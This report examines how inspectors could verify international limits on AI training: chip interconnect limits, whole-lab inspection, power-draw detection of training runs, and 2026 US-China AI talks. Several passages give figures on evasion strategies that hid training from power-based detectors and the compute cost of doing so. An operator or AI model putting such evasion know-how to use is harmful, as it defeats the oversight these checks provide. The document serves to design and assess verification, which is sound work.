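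Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the cables between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could confirm this by examining and monitoring the equipment, without reading any code.

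Training a model across several groups of chips requires sending far more data between them than running a model does. A group that generates 100,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, has to send out 0.4 megabytes a second. One update to a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per parameter, is 2 terabytes. Sending it would take more than two days over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second, and a large training run requires thousands of updates. A group of 128 H100s could still train a model by itself, but it would need 226 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. New training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective, so inspectors would have to revise it from time to time.

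Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, go further in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question employees, visit data centers, and read internal messages, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. The companies already keep detailed logs, and most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI to search this material for violations.

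This would give inspectors information that a power meter or a rerun doesn't provide, such as whether AI systems were doing research by themselves. It would also expose nearly everything the companies want to protect. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets are already leaking, because employees move between companies, publish research and may be vulnerable to bribery or coercion, and a determined state could break into the computers anyway.

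That reply is reasonable about individual ideas, but inspectors allowed to read everything would learn more than spies who steal occasionally. A company's lead also depends on thousands of small details that a spy might never find. The country with the better models would lose more from mutual inspection, so it would agree only if it strongly feared AI itself. Choussat and Khoja accept this, but think mass unemployment, new weapons or AI systems out of control could create the same fear in both countries.

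They also think governments could rule out hidden projects by auditing chipmakers, because so few companies make the chips. This works better for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's, whose annual output outsiders can estimate only within a factor of nine. China would have to open SMIC's and Huawei's records as well as its AI laboratories.

### Recognizing training from power draw

A power meter might detect training without giving inspectors access to any files. At the end of each training step, the chips update the model's parameters, which takes less power than the calculations before it. In a large run, the chips also pause about once a second to exchange data. The power draw therefore rises and falls in a regular rhythm, which ordinary use of a model usually doesn't produce. Four studies published in 2026 tested how reliably a computer can recognize this pattern.

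*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and power draw, taken once a second. Collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the chip. But the owner's software reports the readings, so a dishonest owner could falsify them.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by using a probe that an inspector could own. They clamped it around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of workload. They then trained a program to classify each workload as training, inference or something else.

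Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured one H200, for 23.4 hours. Kimpson's detector learned only from recordings of permitted work and flagged anything unfamiliar, so it didn't need examples of cheating.

Inspectors are unlikely to get a probe on every chip, so it is more realistic to meter the power supply of a rack or a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied that case using simulated power readings, because operators don't publish suitable measurements of whole sites. Its method detected AI training as long as the meter took at least two readings a second.

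| Study | Overall result | Against evasion | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98% accuracy | 43% detected in the hardest case | Not comparable |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | Hardest case 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | Added rule set to cause none in ordinary recordings |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of training detected in five-second windows | All 188 hidden episodes detected, after 3 seconds on average (median) | One in 8.8 hours |
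| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of runs detected in five minutes | In the hardest case, 87% of runs detected within a day | 1% of five-minute windows, or about 0.1% of full-day runs |

The October study tried eight evasion strategies. The strongest hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, and 13% of runs escaped detection for a whole day. Monitoring for longer wouldn't have helped much, because this detector would probably never have caught 25 of the 200 simulated runs. The evidence against them didn't build up over time.

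But a developer using the strategy would need 93% more compute to train an equally good model. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s would take 56 days instead of 29, giving informants and other detection methods more time to reveal it. The 93% figure comes from experiments with a model of only 30 million parameters, so the extra compute needed for a leading model could be quite different. Gargiulo and Kulp's four strategies also slowed training, by 28–69%.

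Such burdens might deter a state rushing to match a rival's best model, but a state with spare chips that wants only one dangerous ability might accept them.

### False alarms and faulty recordings

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for a single chip, but at the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Kimpson observed only one false alarm, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Even so, a large data center would clearly need some way to combine the signals before anyone investigated.

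A single meter for the whole site makes this easier. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate per window would still produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows, and alarms went off on only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a forbidden run. Real sites may have more false alarms, because other software and a chip's own power controls can produce a rhythm like that of training. An alarm therefore justifies rerunning some work but doesn't prove a violation.

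Kimpson's method also depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. When the recordings left out idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so any inspector would have noticed the mistake. With another faulty set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms, so an inspector would have had no sign of the fault.

Inspectors can look for this problem by running some training themselves and seeing whether the monitor reacts. The properly prepared monitor flagged 100% of such training, and the silent one flagged 0.17%. This test isn't enough, because Kimpson found that another kind of faulty recording produced a monitor that recognized ordinary training but missed disguised training. So inspectors would have to supervise the recordings as carefully as the check itself.

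Both studies of electrical current used a single H200 chip hosted by Amodo. Nobody has yet shown that the results hold for thousands of chips working together, or for Huawei's chips. Changes in AI could also make the distinction between training and inference less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. Developers can get more out of existing models by letting them compute for longer before they answer, and a rule that covers only training would miss those gains.

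### Why a power meter can't measure hidden work

A meter is much better at recognizing training than at measuring how much computing took place. The energy a chip uses for one operation depends on the type of arithmetic and the numbers involved. Suppose a declared job could use anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy, and the meter shows 100. The job may have used all 100, or it may have used 80 while undeclared work used the other 20.

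*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measures this uncertainty on Nvidia's A100 chips. It expresses the maximum hidden work that a meter can't rule out as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed, counting operations in the declared type of arithmetic.

| What inspectors have | Hidden work they can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Power meter alone, worst case | 1.16 times the machine's capacity |
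| Power meter alone, amount the study showed an operator could hide | At least 0.41 |
| Power meter, rerunning and the study's other restrictions | 0.059 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster type of arithmetic than the declared work. A power meter alone therefore puts almost no limit on the total. This result supports combining sensors with rerunning, as the six-layer proposal does. Baker led that proposal and also co-authored this result.

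Even the best figure leaves room for a violation. If it also applied to H100s, the hidden work in a data center with 10,000 of them over 90 days could reach:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.059 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is more than four times the ceiling in the example agreement, though less than half of 10²⁵. The study's method is designed never to understate the hidden work, so the real amount may be smaller. But for a site of this size, governments could enforce a ceiling of 10²⁵ with much more confidence than one of 10²⁴.

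### What governments have agreed

Some of the pressure to develop these tools has come from inside the AI companies. On July 28, 2026, employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

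More than 1,200 people had signed the statement when The Decoder published *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued elsewhere for keeping the American lead as large as possible, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement asks for the ability to slow down, not for a pause. Some signatories had doubts, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea.

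In late September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to start a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two presidents also agreed to set up what the Chinese foreign ministry called a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

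The channel is for emergencies. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could use the channel to explain that it wasn't an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. In mid-November the channel still wasn't working, and officials relied mostly on direct contact between senior figures, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

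Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The day after the meeting, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

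Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported a more general appeal by Xi to keep AI under human control.

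By early December, neither government had announced any arrangement for inspecting the other's data centers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The incident channel wouldn't replace inspections, because each government would decide what to report. The promise about military decisions would be harder to verify than a limit on training, since inspectors would need to know how commanders use AI as well as what the chips are doing.
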